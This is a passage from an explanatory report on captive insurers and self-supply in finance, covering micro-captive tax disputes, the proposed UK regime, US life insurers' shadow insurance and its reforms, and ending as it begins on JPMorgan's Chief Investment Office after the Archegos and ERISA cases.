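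A captive can also distribute risk by insuring outsiders. In two 2002 rulings, the IRS accepted a captive that got more than half its business from unrelated parties and another that covered 12 sister companies. Courts have allowed deductions where only about 30% of the business came from outside. Tax law therefore gives some US captives a reason to take on outsiders, although insurance supervisors consider outside business riskier. The PRA proposes to cap most of it at 10%.

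### The micro-captive dispute

In 1986 Congress gave small insurers a tax break, partly to help farmers' mutual insurers in the Midwest. Under section 831(b) of the tax code, an insurer whose premiums are below a limit can choose to pay tax only on its investment income. The limit began at $1.2 million and was $2.8 million in 2024. Captives that use this option are called micro-captives.

The tax break is valuable when the insurer and the insured have the same owner. Suppose a company pays its micro-captive a premium of $2 million. At the 21% federal rate, the deduction saves the company $420,000 in tax, and the captive owes no tax on the premium. If an outside insurer would have charged $200,000 for the same cover, the other $1.8 million is really savings, and the owner has put off or avoided $378,000 of tax on it.

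*Avrahami v. Commissioner*, which the US Tax Court decided in 2017, was the first major case. The Avrahamis owned jewellery stores and commercial property companies. Their businesses' insurance bill rose from about $150,000 in 2006 to more than $1.1 million in 2009, after Mrs Avrahami set up a captive. Nobody claimed on the captive's policies until the IRS had begun an audit. The captive also took part in a pool meant to spread its risk, but the court found that the pool was not a genuine insurer and disallowed the deductions. According to BriefGlance's *Federal Court Deals Blow to IRS, Validating Micro Captive Insurance*, the captives that lost in this line of cases lacked real risk shifting and distribution or charged inflated premiums.

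Ordinary insurance supervision is poorly suited to catching captives that charge their owners inflated premiums. An insurance regulator worries mainly that premiums are too low to cover claims, so a captive that charges ten times the market price looks very safe. The IAIS tells supervisors to watch for excessive premiums, but as a possible source of money for fraudulent claims or commissions. The tax authority had a stronger reason to object because it was the outside party losing money.

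Challenging captives one at a time is slow, so in 2016 the IRS issued a notice requiring many micro-captives to report their arrangements. CIC Services, a company that manages captives, sued, and in 2022 a federal judge in Tennessee struck the notice down because the IRS had not sought public comment or assembled enough evidence. According to Insurance Business' *Same judge, different outcome*, the IRS then proposed a formal rule, received more than 100 comments, and published the final version on 14 January 2025.

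The rule has two tiers. A "transaction of interest" is one the IRS suspects and wants to know more about, while a "listed transaction" is one it has determined to be tax avoidance, with heavier penalties for failing to report it. Both depend on who owns the captive, whether untaxed premiums return to the insured business, for example as a loan, and the captive's loss ratio, roughly the share of premiums spent on claims. According to Current Federal Tax Developments' *U.S. District Court Splits Its Ruling on Micro-Captive Disclosure Mandates*, a loss ratio below 60% can make an arrangement a transaction of interest, while a listed transaction requires a ratio below 30% and a captive at least ten years old.

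Loss ratios are hard to disguise, but they can be misleading. If an honest captive covers a single disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it pays nothing for ten years is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%, so its loss ratio over that decade will most likely be zero.

Federal judges have disagreed about the rule in three decisions that DRM describes. In March 2026 the Tennessee court upheld it against a new challenge from CIC Services, partly because captives that qualify for the tax break can still use it. In April a Texas court hearing a case brought by Drake Plastics kept the transactions of interest but struck down the listed tier, because the IRS had not shown that most of the arrangements in that tier were meant to avoid tax. In June another Texas court ruled against the tax firm Ryan. It accepted that the criteria might catch too many captives but thought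 them reasonable signs of possible avoidance. By 28 July appeals had begun in all three cases.

### The planned UK regime

Many British companies own captives overseas, because the UK has no rules designed for them. The government announced in July 2025 that it would create some. A year later, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, published proposals and consulted on them until 14 October 2026. The regulators expect to introduce the regime in mid-2027, according to the latest official timetable (Bennett, 2026, *UK captive regime implementation expected mid-2027*).

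At first the regime would cover only single-parent captives. The PRA considers them low-risk because the captive and its policyholder share the same interests, the captive knows the risks it insures well, and its failure would do little harm outside the group. The proposals would limit captives to business for which these reasons are likely to hold. Employee benefits such as life and health cover would have to go through an ordinary insurer, with the captive as reinsurer, because employees and their families depend on the payments. A captive could insure connected outsiders such as major suppliers and franchisees, but only up to 10% of its business. The cap would not apply to programmes that cover all the contractors on one of the parent's construction projects.

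A UK captive would need capital equal to 10% of its net insurance liabilities or net premiums, whichever is higher, with a minimum of £100,000. With liabilities of £5 million and premiums of £3 million, it would need £500,000. Only the first £100,000 has to be paid-in capital. Subject to conditions, a bank's letter of credit or a promise of support from the parent can make up the rest. The captive can also lend money back to its parent.

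These last two concessions weaken the separation between the captive and the firm it insures. The IAIS warns that an event that damages a captive may also leave its parent unable to provide promised capital. For example, after a large explosion at the parent's only factory, the captive might hold little except claims on a company in trouble. The PRA can accept this risk more easily because the parent is usually the one owed the money, and fronting insurers back the compulsory cover.

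The PRA aims to decide on complete applications within four to six weeks. It plans to rely more on strong entry standards than on extensive supervision afterwards, so its oversight depends heavily on what a captive's founders know and disclose at the start.

### Competition for captives

A captive can be based almost anywhere, wherever the factories it insures are located. More than 70 jurisdictions have captive laws, including 39 US states, and Vermont's law lets a captive move its legal home out of the state if the commissioner approves. In the *2026 Vermont Captives Fact Sheet*, Davis (2026) told Vermont's legislators that competition "is only getting fiercer" and that the industry had to remain proactive. Captives paid about $33.1 million in premium taxes into the state's general fund in 2024 and supported more than 400 well-paid jobs.

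Vermont taxes captive insurers lightly. A captive pays 0.38% on its first $20 million of direct premiums, so one with $10 million owes $38,000, and no captive owes more than $200,000 a year. One state fund pays for both regulating captives and promoting the industry. The regulator and the trade association work together each year on changes to the captive law. Bigglestone and Provost, both regulators, gave their 2021 presentation with Smith, the association's president.

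Other governments are responding to one another. The UK regulators say they want to attract captives. After their consultation, the Isle of Man began reviewing whether its own planned capital rules were competitive (Hayes, 2026, *Isle of Man revisits captive capital proposals after UK regime consultation*). Sweden has proposed lighter reporting for captives (Bennett, 2026, *Sweden proposes statutory captive definition and reporting relief*). Regulators who compete for business have a reason to resolve doubts in the industry's favour. These changes don't prove that standards are falling, though, since rules written for insurers that serve the public may have been too burdensome for captives.

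Vermont's officials cite experience in defending their record. Bigglestone and colleagues called the state's combination of expertise, infrastructure and innovation the "Gold Standard", and noted that it had licensed 1,220 captives over 40 years. Delaware's regulator and Vermont's trade association objected to a draft of the IAIS's 2015 paper. According to Captive International's *Delaware and Vermont dispute IAIS view on captives regulations* (2015), the association complained that the draft recognised how much risk varies between captives but did not apply this point.

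Public failures of captives seem to have been rare, but this is only limited reassurance about pure captives. When a pure captive runs short, its parent can quietly add money or absorb the loss, and outsiders may never hear of it because filings are confidential. Most of the praise for captives also comes from people who regulate them or sell them services.

The IAIS argues that captives are unlikely to threaten the financial system of the jurisdiction that licenses them, partly because the insured risks and the shareholders are usually elsewhere. This also means the jurisdiction collects fees and taxes while people elsewhere may bear the harm if it supervises poorly. For a pure captive, the harm falls mostly on the parent, which chose the jurisdiction. This conflict of interest is more serious when a captive's obligations can be traced back to members of the public, as they can when a life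 insurer sets one up.

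## What happened when life insurers moved liabilities to their own captives?

In the early 2000s, US life insurers began to set up captives and transfer policies sold to the public to them. Regulators had accepted light rules for pure captives because the customer was also the owner. An insurer owns a life insurance captive, but the people who depend on it include families waiting for a death benefit and retirees living on an annuity, a contract that pays a regular income. The NAIC calls these captives "fundamentally different" from those that other companies use to insure themselves.

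The insurer that sold the policy still owed the customer the money due under it. But some of the assets backing the policy were now held by a sister company with looser capital rules and confidential accounts.

### The XXX and AXXX reserves

Insurers set up most of these captives in response to two rules about reserves. Term life insurance covers a person for a fixed number of years, often at the same premium throughout. The risk of death rises with age, so the insurer collects more than it needs at first and less than it needs later. It has to hold the early surplus as a reserve.

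Suppose an insurer sells a group of two-year policies and expects claims of 80 in the first year and 200 in the second. Ignoring interest and profit, it charges 140 a year. After the first year it has a reserve of 60, which it will need on top of the second premium to pay the second year's claims. If the regulator then tells it to assume 20% more deaths in the second year, expected claims rise to 240 and the reserve to 100, so a fairly small change in the assumed death rate raises the reserve by two thirds.

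*The Use of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance* (Harrington 2014) describes how some insurers in the 1990s reduced their reserves by selling policies with a low premium and a contractual right to raise it steeply in later years. The insurers had little intention of using that right, but they could calculate their reserves as if they would collect the higher premiums. The NAIC responded in January 2000 with Regulation XXX, which required much larger reserves for new term policies. A companion rule in 2003, AXXX, did the same for certain universal life policies, which combine cover with savings and guarantee that cover continues even if the savings run low.

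Insurers complained that the new rules required them to hold far more than the policies would ever cost. The official mortality tables were cautious, and regulators seldom updated them although people were living longer. Insurers called the excess over a realistic estimate, or economic reserve, "redundant" and argued that holding capital against it would push up premiums. The complaint had some merit. Harrington notes that even New York's regulator, the industry's sharpest critic on this subject, accepted that the required reserves for some products were well above the economic ones and proposed to lower them. Still, insurers have an interest in keeping their estimates of the economic reserve low, as the policies of the 1990s had shown.

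### How a captive reduced the reserve

An insurer could pass the policies to an independent reinsurer that followed looser accounting rules, but this was expensive. In 2002, South Carolina passed a law that let life insurers set up captives to take on the policies at lower cost, and other states followed.

Suppose an insurer has assets of 420 (the numbers are invented). The rules require it to hold reserves of 100 for its term policies and 300 for the rest of its business. Its capital (assets minus reserves) is therefore 20, or 5% of reserves. Its actuaries estimate that 60 would be enough for the term policies.

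The parent company sets up a captive, and the insurer pays the captive 60 to reinsure the term policies. The captive puts the 60 in a trust for the insurer's benefit. It covers the other 40 with a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the insurer up to that amount on request. The parent guarantees the letter, so it must repay the bank for anything the bank pays out. The trust and the letter add up to 100, so the insurer can take the full 100 off its reserves after giving up only 60 in assets.

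| | Before the deal | After the deal | After a dividend of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's assets | 420 | 360 | 320 |
| Insurer's required reserves | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Insurer's capital | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Capital as a share of reserves | 5% | 20% | 6.7% |
| Assets in the captive's trust | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Assets of insurer and captive together | 420 | 420 | 380 |

The insurer's capital ratio has quadrupled, but the group owes the same benefits to the same people and has the same 420 to pay them with. If more people die than expected and the term policies cost 90, the group has to find an extra 30 whether or not it uses the captive. If it does, the trust pays 60 and the bank pays 30, which the parent then repays. The ratio can improve because US insurance rules concentrate on individual companies rather than groups, as Schwarcz (2015) observed in *A Critical Take on Group Regulation of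 Insurers in the United States*.

The danger arises when the group uses the new capital. In the last column, the insurer pays the 40 to its parent, which passes it on to shareholders. The insurer's ratio still looks better than at the start, but there is less money behind the policies. The group now has 380. It needs 360 if the actuaries were right about the 60, but 400 if the term policies cost the full 100, which would leave it 20 short. The bank will still pay, but the parent will then owe the bank money it has already given to shareholders. An insurer that keeps the 40 and uses it to sell more policies also ends up with less capital behind each one.

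The insurer here has the same parent as the captive, so it lacks an independent fronting insurer's reason to doubt the captive. The only outsider is the bank, and if the parent guarantees repayment, the bank has more reason to study the parent's finances than the mortality estimate. Harrington reported that by 2014 insurers were using fewer such guarantees and more "non-recourse" letters of credit, under which the bank cannot recover its money from the parent. The bank then has to check the estimate itself.

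### New York's investigation

In June 2013, after an inquiry of nearly a year, New York's Department of Financial Services published a critical report on these deals, which it called "shadow insurance". According to Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Says Life Insurers' Use of 'Shadow Insurance' Could Hurt Policyholders* (2013), the department used state insurance law to make every life insurer based in New York hand over information about its transactions. It examined 80 insurers and found that 17 had used such deals to move $48 billion of claims to affiliates. It did not name the 17.

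Insurers had not disclosed the parent's guarantee in their annual statements for about $38 billion of the total. Some of the backing was also weaker than in the example above. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, listed the types that the department had found:

- **Conditional letters of credit**, which the bank has to honour only if certain conditions are met, backed $7.3 billion.
- **"Hollow assets"** came to $9.6 billion. These were letters of credit that captives counted as assets, although nobody had drawn any money from them.
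- **"Naked" parental guarantees** backed $1.7 billion, with no bank involved and no money set aside.

Six insurers had also passed policies to an insurer in another state, which then passed them to the original insurer's captive, so that the link was harder to see.

The department said that insurers had used most of the deals to make their capital look larger without raising money or reducing risk. Benjamin Lawsky, who headed the department, blamed a "regulatory race to the bottom" among states and asked the others to consider a moratorium on new deals. New York had already stopped approving them in October 2011. MetLife's chief executive told investors that the inquiry was an important reason for "taking a closer look at our offshore reinsurance subsidiary", as quoted in Financial Advisor's *New York Faults Life Insurers In Regulatory 'Race to Bottom'* (2013).

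Harrington, whose study the American Council of Life Insurers paid for, denied that these deals were hidden. The insurer's home state had to approve each deal, and if the captive was in the US, its state usually had to as well. Rating agencies had published analyses of such deals since 2004, but the New York report did not mention these analyses. Moody's, one of the agencies, said in August 2013 that the risks were "already incorporated into ratings".

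Regulators and rating agencies knew that life insurers were moving liabilities to their own captives, but the captives' accounts were confidential. Often, even regulators in other states where the policyholders lived could not see them. A Moody's report subtitled "Where Life Insurers' Reserve and Capital Requirements Disappear" listed the lack of transparency as a drawback.

The department cited no case of an unpaid policyholder claim, according to the Associated Press' *NY faults 17 life insurers for shifting risks*. That is some evidence for the industry's view, but a 20-year policy sold after Regulation XXX would not reach its most expensive years until around 2020, so problems from too small a reserve were unlikely to appear by 2013.

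### Koijen and Yogo's estimates

New York's figures covered one state, but *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016, *Econometrica*) measured the practice across the country. It used filings from 2002 to 2012 of Schedule S, in which US insurers list their reinsurance agreements each year. It counted a company as a shadow reinsurer if it belonged to the same group as the insurer, was not authorised in the insurer's home state, and had no rating from AM Best, an agency that specialises in insurers. An unauthorised reinsurer does not face the same capital and reporting rules as the insurer.

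The liabilities that life insurers moved to shadow reinsurers, their own captives, grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. Only 78 companies used shadow reinsurers in 2012, but these companies had about half the market. They had passed on 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from 2 cents in 2002. Reinsurance with independent companies hardly grew after 2006. Koijen and Yogo found that MetLife's main insurer in New York had $39.1 billion of net reinsurance, nearly three times its own capital, but only $5.7 billion left the MetLife group.

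The filings show what insurers passed on, but not what the captives held against it. To estimate the risk, Koijen and Yogo had to make two assumptions: that the captives had no capital of their own, and that the policies they took on were as risky as those the insurer kept. If *L* is the liabilities an insurer kept and *S* is what it passed to shadow reinsurers, its adjusted capital ratio is

adjusted ratio = reported ratio × *L* / (*L* + *S*).

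An insurer that has passed on a quarter of its liabilities loses a quarter of its risk-based capital ratio, which compares its capital with the amount its risks require. For the average company using shadow insurance in 2012, the ratio fell from 208% to 155%. Koijen and Yogo's *Supplement to "Shadow Insurance"* (2016) equates this with a drop of three rating notches, from A to B+. The chance of default within ten years rises to 3.0%, 3.5 times the figure that the reported ratings imply.

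Iowa published the accounts of eight captives, which provide some evidence on the first assumption. Under the ordinary rules for insurers, six of the eight would have had significantly negative capital, and the total for all eight in 2014 would have been minus $2.7 billion. The captive in the invented example would also have a deficit, of 40, because it has 60 in real assets against a required reserve of 100. The Iowa accounts show that captives did not fund the whole required reserve, and by that standard the assumption of zero capital looks generous to them. The accounts don't show whether the missing part was ever needed.

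Harrington made several objections to a 2014 draft of the study. Koijen and Yogo had found that insurers using shadow reinsurers got about the same ratings as similar insurers that did not, and inferred that AM Best was overlooking the risk. Harrington pointed out that the result would be the same if AM Best had examined the deals and already allowed for them, which AM Best said it did by analysing each group as a whole. He also thought that scaling down the capital ratio in proportion was too crude, because the agency's formula accounts for different risks seldom going wrong together.

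The most consequential objection was to how Koijen and Yogo measured default. They had used AM Best's data on "impairment", which includes any case in which a regulator steps in, even if policyholders eventually get all their money. Later versions of the paper multiply the impairment rates by 0.22, because 71 of the 325 impaired life insurers became insolvent. That change alone would cut their highest estimate of the industry's expected loss from $70 billion to about $15 billion, close to the revised figure of $14.4 billion.

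The working papers and the article therefore give quite different numbers:

| Version | Expected loss for the industry | Market without shadow insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Koijen and Yogo, October 2013 | At least $15.7 billion higher | Cost of issuing a policy 1.8% higher |
| 2014 draft, as described by Harrington | $28 billion or $70 billion, up from $9 billion | Cost 18% higher, 23% less insurance sold |
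| Koijen and Yogo, February 2015 | $14.4 billion, up from $4.9 billion | Prices 10–21% higher, 7–16% less insurance sold |
| 2016 article and supplement | $14.4 billion, up from $4.9 billion | Prices 10% higher, 7% less insurance sold |

The estimated growth of shadow insurance barely changed between versions. The effect on risk-based capital was 49 percentage points for the median company in 2013 and 53 points for the average company from 2015.

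The last column estimates the benefit to customers. Koijen and Yogo modeled the market using the prices of ten-year policies for 30-year-old men, and asked what would happen if the captives disappeared. Harrington warned that such models give highly variable results, and the estimate's jump from 1.8% to 18% between drafts supports his warning. Both sides agreed that captives probably made life insurance cheaper, but disagreed about whether the saving came from avoiding wasteful rules or from taking risks that others would have to pay for.

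The others who bear the loss are mainly competing insurers. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty associations pay its policyholders, up to a limit, and collect the money from the surviving companies, which can deduct it from their taxes. The expected loss of $14.4 billion was 26% of everything the guaranty associations could raise.

Koijen and Yogo were more cautious by 2016. The abstract of their 2015 draft presented the effects on capital and default as findings, but the published abstract gives no figures for either. They wrote that they "cannot conclusively tell" whether shadow insurance merely offset inefficient rules or increased expected losses, and they asked states to publish the captives' accounts.

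### The reforms

The NAIC tightened the rules for captives and also reduced the reason for using them.

The first step was Actuarial Guideline 48, which took effect on 1 January 2015. It allows XXX and AXXX deals with captives but sets national standards for the assets behind them. An insurer must calculate how much of the reserve needs "primary security", which means sound assets such as cash and ordinary bonds. It can use other kinds of backing only for the rest. If the term policies in the example needed 70 of primary security, the captive could no longer hold only 60 in its trust. The guideline does not cover policies issued before 2015 that were already part of a captive deal.

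The NAIC later put the same principles into Model Regulation 787, which states can adopt as law. By August 2025, 42 jurisdictions had done so, and nine still relied on the guideline. The NAIC also used its accreditation programme, which checks that each state's insurance supervision meets a common standard. Since 2016 the programme has covered captives that take on XXX and AXXX business, variable annuities or long-term care insurance. A state that uses weak rules to attract such captives now risks losing its accreditation.

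Principle-based reserving, compulsory since 2020, addressed the original complaint. Insurers now base reserves for new policies more on their own experience and a range of economic conditions, and less on one fixed formula. If this lowers the required reserve in the example from 100 to 65, the insurer has only 5 left to finance and may not find a captive worthwhile.

Opinions of the package differed. In *The Economics and Regulation of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance*, another industry-funded study, Harrington (2015) doubted that the new rules for captives were needed, given the planned change in reserves. Lawsky, by contrast, called a report that the NAIC had commissioned a "Trojan horse" for a risky new system, according to Law360's *Lawsky Blasts Report On 'Shadow Insurance' Transactions*.

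The reforms probably worked for the products they were written for. The NAIC says that principle-based reserving has substantially reduced the incentive to use captives for this purpose, which is plausible, though the NAIC is judging its own policy. Part of the slowdown came before the reforms. *Risk of Life Insurers* (Koijen and Yogo 2017) found that shadow insurance had grown more slowly since 2009, partly because New York and California were paying closer attention. From 2011 to 2013, the life insurance part of shadow insurance stayed at about $208 billion, while the annuity part grew from $134 billion to $163 billion. XXX and AXXX do not apply to annuities, so avoiding those two rules cannot have been the only motive.

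### The move offshore

Annuities have since become the centre of a much larger business. By the end of 2025, US life insurers had passed $1.06 trillion of general-account reserves to offshore reinsurers, according to Bloomberg's *US life insurers push more risk offshore* (2026). This was nearly 52% of all such reinsurance, and the first time offshore companies had taken more than domestic ones. Bermuda is by far the largest destination. Its share of the reserves that US life insurers pass on was 26% in 2020 (Araullo, *US life insurers boost offshore reinsurance cessions to Bermuda*, 2025). By the end of 2025 it was about 41%, or $1.1 trillion of $2.7 trillion, according to figures from the research firm ALIRT (Mixides, *ALIRT research finds US life insurers continue expanding Bermuda reinsurance activity*, 2026).

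These totals include deals with independent reinsurers, which transfer risk out of the group. Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Offshore life reinsurance deals top $107bn as Bermuda dominates* cites AM Best figures showing that the share going to offshore affiliates rose from 40% in 2020 to more than 61% in 2025. This is probably a share of what insurers passed to affiliates, since offshore reinsurers of every kind took only about half of the total. In 2025, however, new deals with independent reinsurers were larger than those with affiliates for the first time in three years.

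Insurers are again attracted by a lower reserve, but here it comes from the assumed return on investments instead of the assumed death rate. Offshore regulators can let a reinsurer calculate its reserve from the yield on the assets it holds, and can accept a wider range of assets. Suppose an insurer owes a customer 100 in ten years. If it has to assume a return of 4% a year, it needs a reserve of about 68. If it can assume 6% because it holds higher-yielding loans, it needs only about 56. The higher yield usually compensates for a greater risk of default or for assets that are hard to sell, so riskier investments allow a smaller reserve.

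Insurers owned by private equity firms and asset managers account for nearly half of the reserves passed to offshore affiliates but only a quarter of all reserves passed on, according to Retirement Income Journal's *AM Best marks growth of offshore reinsurance*. AM Best attributes part of the growth in offshore reinsurance to "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that companies move business to wherever the rules are easiest. It sees "pockets of concern" that reinsurers might not have enough capital to pay claims under stress, but considers the US industry as a whole financially healthy.

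The reforms alone don't explain why this business moved abroad. Bermuda, Barbados and the Cayman Islands already had 46% of reinsurance within groups in 2012, before any of the reforms, and the growth since then has come mostly from annuities. But the reforms mainly targeted two reserve rules and the captives insurers used to avoid them, and left open other ways of lowering reserves.

The NAIC's latest response, Actuarial Guideline 55, took effect at the end of 2025 and applies to large reinsurance deals wherever the reinsurer is based. It requires US insurers to test whether the assets backing the policies they have reinsured would produce enough cash to pay the claims. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The Globalization of Asset Intensive Reinsurance* (2026) reports that, during the consultation, critics said demands for extra reserves or collateral could breach international agreements on the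 treatment of foreign reinsurers. It is too early to know whether the tests will change what insurers do.

### PHL Variable

PHL Variable, a life insurer in Connecticut, owned two captives, Concord Re and Palisado Re, that reinsured its policies. On 20 May 2024 a court put all three companies into rehabilitation, which gives the state's insurance commissioner control of them, according to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *PHL Variable Insurance Company Rehabilitation*. Regulators first put the shortfall at about $900 million. Audited accounts later showed liabilities of $6.05 billion and capital of minus $2.294 billion, according to *PHL Audit Shows $6B In Liabilities, $2.3B Negative Surplus Amid Rehabilitation* (Mealey's, 2026).

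A group of policyholders alleges that PHL's owner emptied the company through "sham, circular" reinsurance with affiliates in Connecticut, Vermont and the Cayman Islands, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PHL Variable liquidation*. Nobody has established that the captives caused PHL's failure. The policyholders also say that state regulators had approved some of the deals. If that is true, it would weaken Harrington's argument that requiring approval protects customers. The captives were no help when PHL ran short of money, since they failed with it.

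Guaranty associations should fully protect about 70% of PHL Variable's policyholders, according to Insurance Business' *PHL Variable prepares for liquidation amid buyer search* (2026). Others have policies worth more than the associations' limits. One group paid $20 million in premiums to keep its coverage during the rehabilitation and now expects to lose more than $120 million in benefits, according to Araullo's *Policyholders face $120 million in losses as PHL Variable slides into liquidation*. Regulators have since put off the liquidation until 2027.

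## What do other in-house financial units show about self-supply?

Captives are one kind of in-house financial unit. Rich families run their own investment firms, large employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves, and banks trade with their own money. In the US, each of these has had less scrutiny than a business that serves the public and has caused trouble for outsiders.

### Archegos and the family office exemption

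A family office is a firm that manages one family's money and has no outside clients. US investment advisers normally have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which can then inspect them. Congress exempted family offices in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the SEC set the conditions a year later. They may advise only "family clients", meaning relatives, their trusts and companies, and some senior employees. Family clients must own the office, family members must control it, and it may not offer its services to the public. The reasoning resembles the argument about home kitchens, since a family managing its own money has no outside clients to protect.

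Archegos Capital Management was the family office of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager in New York. It made most of its bets through total return swaps, which let it profit from a share without owning it. For example, to bet on $100 million of a company's shares, Archegos would sign a swap with a bank and put up $7.5 million as margin, a deposit against losses. The bank would buy the shares, pay Archegos any rise in their price and charge it for any fall. If the shares rose 10%, Archegos would make $10 million on its $7.5 million deposit. If they fell 10% and Archegos couldn't pay, the bank would keep the deposit, sell the shares for $90 million and lose $2.5 million.

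Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, agreed to the 7.5% figure in 2019 after Archegos said rival banks offered better terms, according to The TRADE's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*.

Swaps also hid the size of Archegos's bets. Large investment managers, family offices included, must publish their US shareholdings every quarter on the SEC's Form 13F, but the form leaves out swaps, as The Corporate Law Academy's *Analysis of the Week* explains. The banks owned the shares, so Archegos did not appear among a company's large shareholders. Archegos also spread its trades over several banks, each of which saw only its own part. A bank might have thought it could sell its shares in a day or two, not knowing that several others would be selling the same stock.

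According to the SEC's charges, quoted by Caproasia, Archegos had about $1.5 billion of assets in March 2020 and $160 billion of exposure a year later. Its own assets had by then grown to about $36 billion on paper, so it had more than four dollars of exposure for each dollar of assets. When share prices fell in March 2021, Archegos could not meet its banks' demands for more margin. Paul, Weiss' *Credit Suisse Publishes Independent Review of Archegos Losses* dates its default to 25 March. The banks sold the shares, which pushed prices down further. They lost about $10 billion in total, just over half of it at Credit Suisse, as Hetzner (2021) reported.

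Hwang lost far more than any of the banks. Others lost $10 billion because his assets were limited, which is the problem Shavell described. But Hwang took the risk with tens of billions of his own money at stake. An owner can misjudge a danger, or enjoy it, even when he would bear most of the loss.

#### Why the banks didn't stop it

The banks' position was rather like a fronting insurer's, with their own money at risk and the power to demand more security. Credit Suisse had been trying to move Archegos to terms that would raise its margin. Archegos ignored it and asked for money back, and from 11 to 19 March the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral. The bank's risk managers believed their contracts gave them no right to refuse, according to BloombergQuint's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*.

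Credit Suisse's board commissioned a review from the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which held more than 80 interviews over three months. The firm blamed management more than Archegos's secrecy. Caixin Global's *Incompetence Caused Archegos Bust That Wiped Billions From Chinese Edtech Firms* (2021) quotes the firm's finding that the bank had "enabled Archegos's voracious risk-taking" in pursuit of short-term profit. The unit that dealt with Archegos ignored the danger that the bank's systems had detected.

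Thomas Gottstein, then Credit Suisse's chief executive, put more weight on the exemption. He told reporters that a family office like Archegos "did not disclose positions like a normal hedge fund would do", as quoted by Fortune (2021). His explanation has some merit, but registration alone would not have shown the banks one another's swaps. Regulators also had some information already. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that US rules required swap dealers to file quarterly reports on their risk exposures. But each report covered a single dealer, and nobody was in charge of adding up the positions across banks.

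#### What changed

Credit Suisse ousted nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay, Bloomberg reported. It then gave up most of its hedge fund financing business, and after further troubles its rival UBS took it over in 2023. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

The exemption survived. In 2021 a House committee approved a bill that would have limited it to offices with less than $750 million and denied it to people with a record of financial misconduct, but the bill did not become law. Hwang, who had paid to settle insider-trading charges in 2012, would probably have failed both tests. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring anyone with a very large swap position to disclose it promptly. That rule would have applied whether or not the holder had clients, so it suits the Archegos case better than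 registration does. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

### Employers that pay health costs themselves

Many American employers self-fund their health plans, which means they pay their employees' medical bills out of their own funds instead of buying insurance. They hire an insurance company to process the claims, so an employee may carry a Blue Cross card without knowing that the employer pays for an operation.

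The law treats self-funded health plans differently from insured ones. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides "any and all State laws" that relate to an employee benefit plan, as quoted in Groom Law Group's *Gobeille v Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (2022). An exception lets states keep regulating insurance, but another clause stops them from treating an employer's own plan as an insurer. If a state requires health insurance to cover fertility treatment, a policy bought there must include it, but an employer that self-funds can leave it out. As Coase's argument predicts, this gives employers a reason to self-fund.

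Congress exempted these plans so that a company with staff in many states could follow one set of rules, not because it thought the plans affected nobody else. They plainly affect employees, and ERISA sets federal duties for the people who run a plan. The exemption left a gap where states wanted something that federal law did not provide.

#### Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual

One such thing was claims data. Vermont required everyone who paid for health care to send it to a state database, so that officials could see what treatments cost and compare hospitals. NASHP, an organisation of state health officials, counted 18 states with such laws in 2016 and 20 more considering one.

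Liberty Mutual, an insurance company, self-funded a health plan that covered more than 80,000 current and former employees and family members in all 50 states, according to the law firm Mintz. Fewer than 200 of these people lived in Vermont, so Liberty itself did not have to report under Vermont's reporting law. But Blue Cross, which processed the plan's claims, served enough Vermonters to fall under the law, and the state subpoenaed it for Liberty's data. Liberty told Blue Cross not to comply and sued, as Midpage's *Gobeille v. Liberty Mut. Ins* (2016) recounts.

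A federal district court sided with Vermont, an appeals court reversed it, and in March 2016 the Supreme Court ruled for Liberty by six votes to two. Justice Kennedy's opinion treated reporting and record-keeping as central to running a plan. The Court reasoned that every other state could set its own requirements if Vermont could, and held that federal law had to prevent "novel, inconsistent and burdensome reporting requirements" (quoted in NASHP's *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual*). Employers had made this argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Gobeille v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* summarises a brief in which it and other business groups complained of conflicting demands from different states.

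The burden on Liberty in this case looks small, because Blue Cross already had the records and was already reporting to Vermont for other customers. Having to report in many formats to many states is a more serious objection, though a common format would have resolved it. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that the ruling would "hugely undermine" the databases.

According to *Medical Record Privacy and State Health Reform After Gobeille v Liberty Mutual*, about 63% of workers with employer health cover were in plans that were wholly or partly self-funded. States could no longer demand these workers' records. The 63% figure overstates the gap in the databases, which also hold records from public programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid. Harlow (2016), in *All Payor Claims Databases*, put the number of people in large employers' self-insured plans at 93 million, when the US population was about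 323 million. If all these plans had stopped reporting, a database of the whole country would have lost a little under 30% of its people. The actual loss was smaller because some employers kept sending data voluntarily.

Most of the missing people work for large employers or have a family member who does, so leaving them out biases a state's price comparisons as well as reducing the data behind them.

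The law firm Pillsbury noted that only Congress or the responsible federal agency could restore the reporting duty. The Labor Department proposed in 2016 to collect more health data from plans itself but never completed the rule. In December 2020 Congress told the department to set a standard format in which self-funded plans could report to state databases. This addressed employers' complaint about inconsistent formats but left reporting voluntary.

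### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

In the third case, no law exempted the in-house unit from oversight. JPMorgan Chase was the largest bank in the US, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had a permanent team of examiners there. Yet in 2012 a unit that served only the bank itself lost at least $6.2 billion on trades the examiners knew little about.

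The unit, the Chief Investment Office (CIO), had no clients. It invested about $350 billion, mostly deposits that the bank had not lent out, and put most of it into safe bonds. It also ran a Synthetic Credit Portfolio of derivatives whose value depended on whether companies would default. The bank described the portfolio as a hedge, meaning that it should make money when the bank's loans lost money. A unit that invests a bank's spare cash and hedges its loan losses does not look like it needs close attention.

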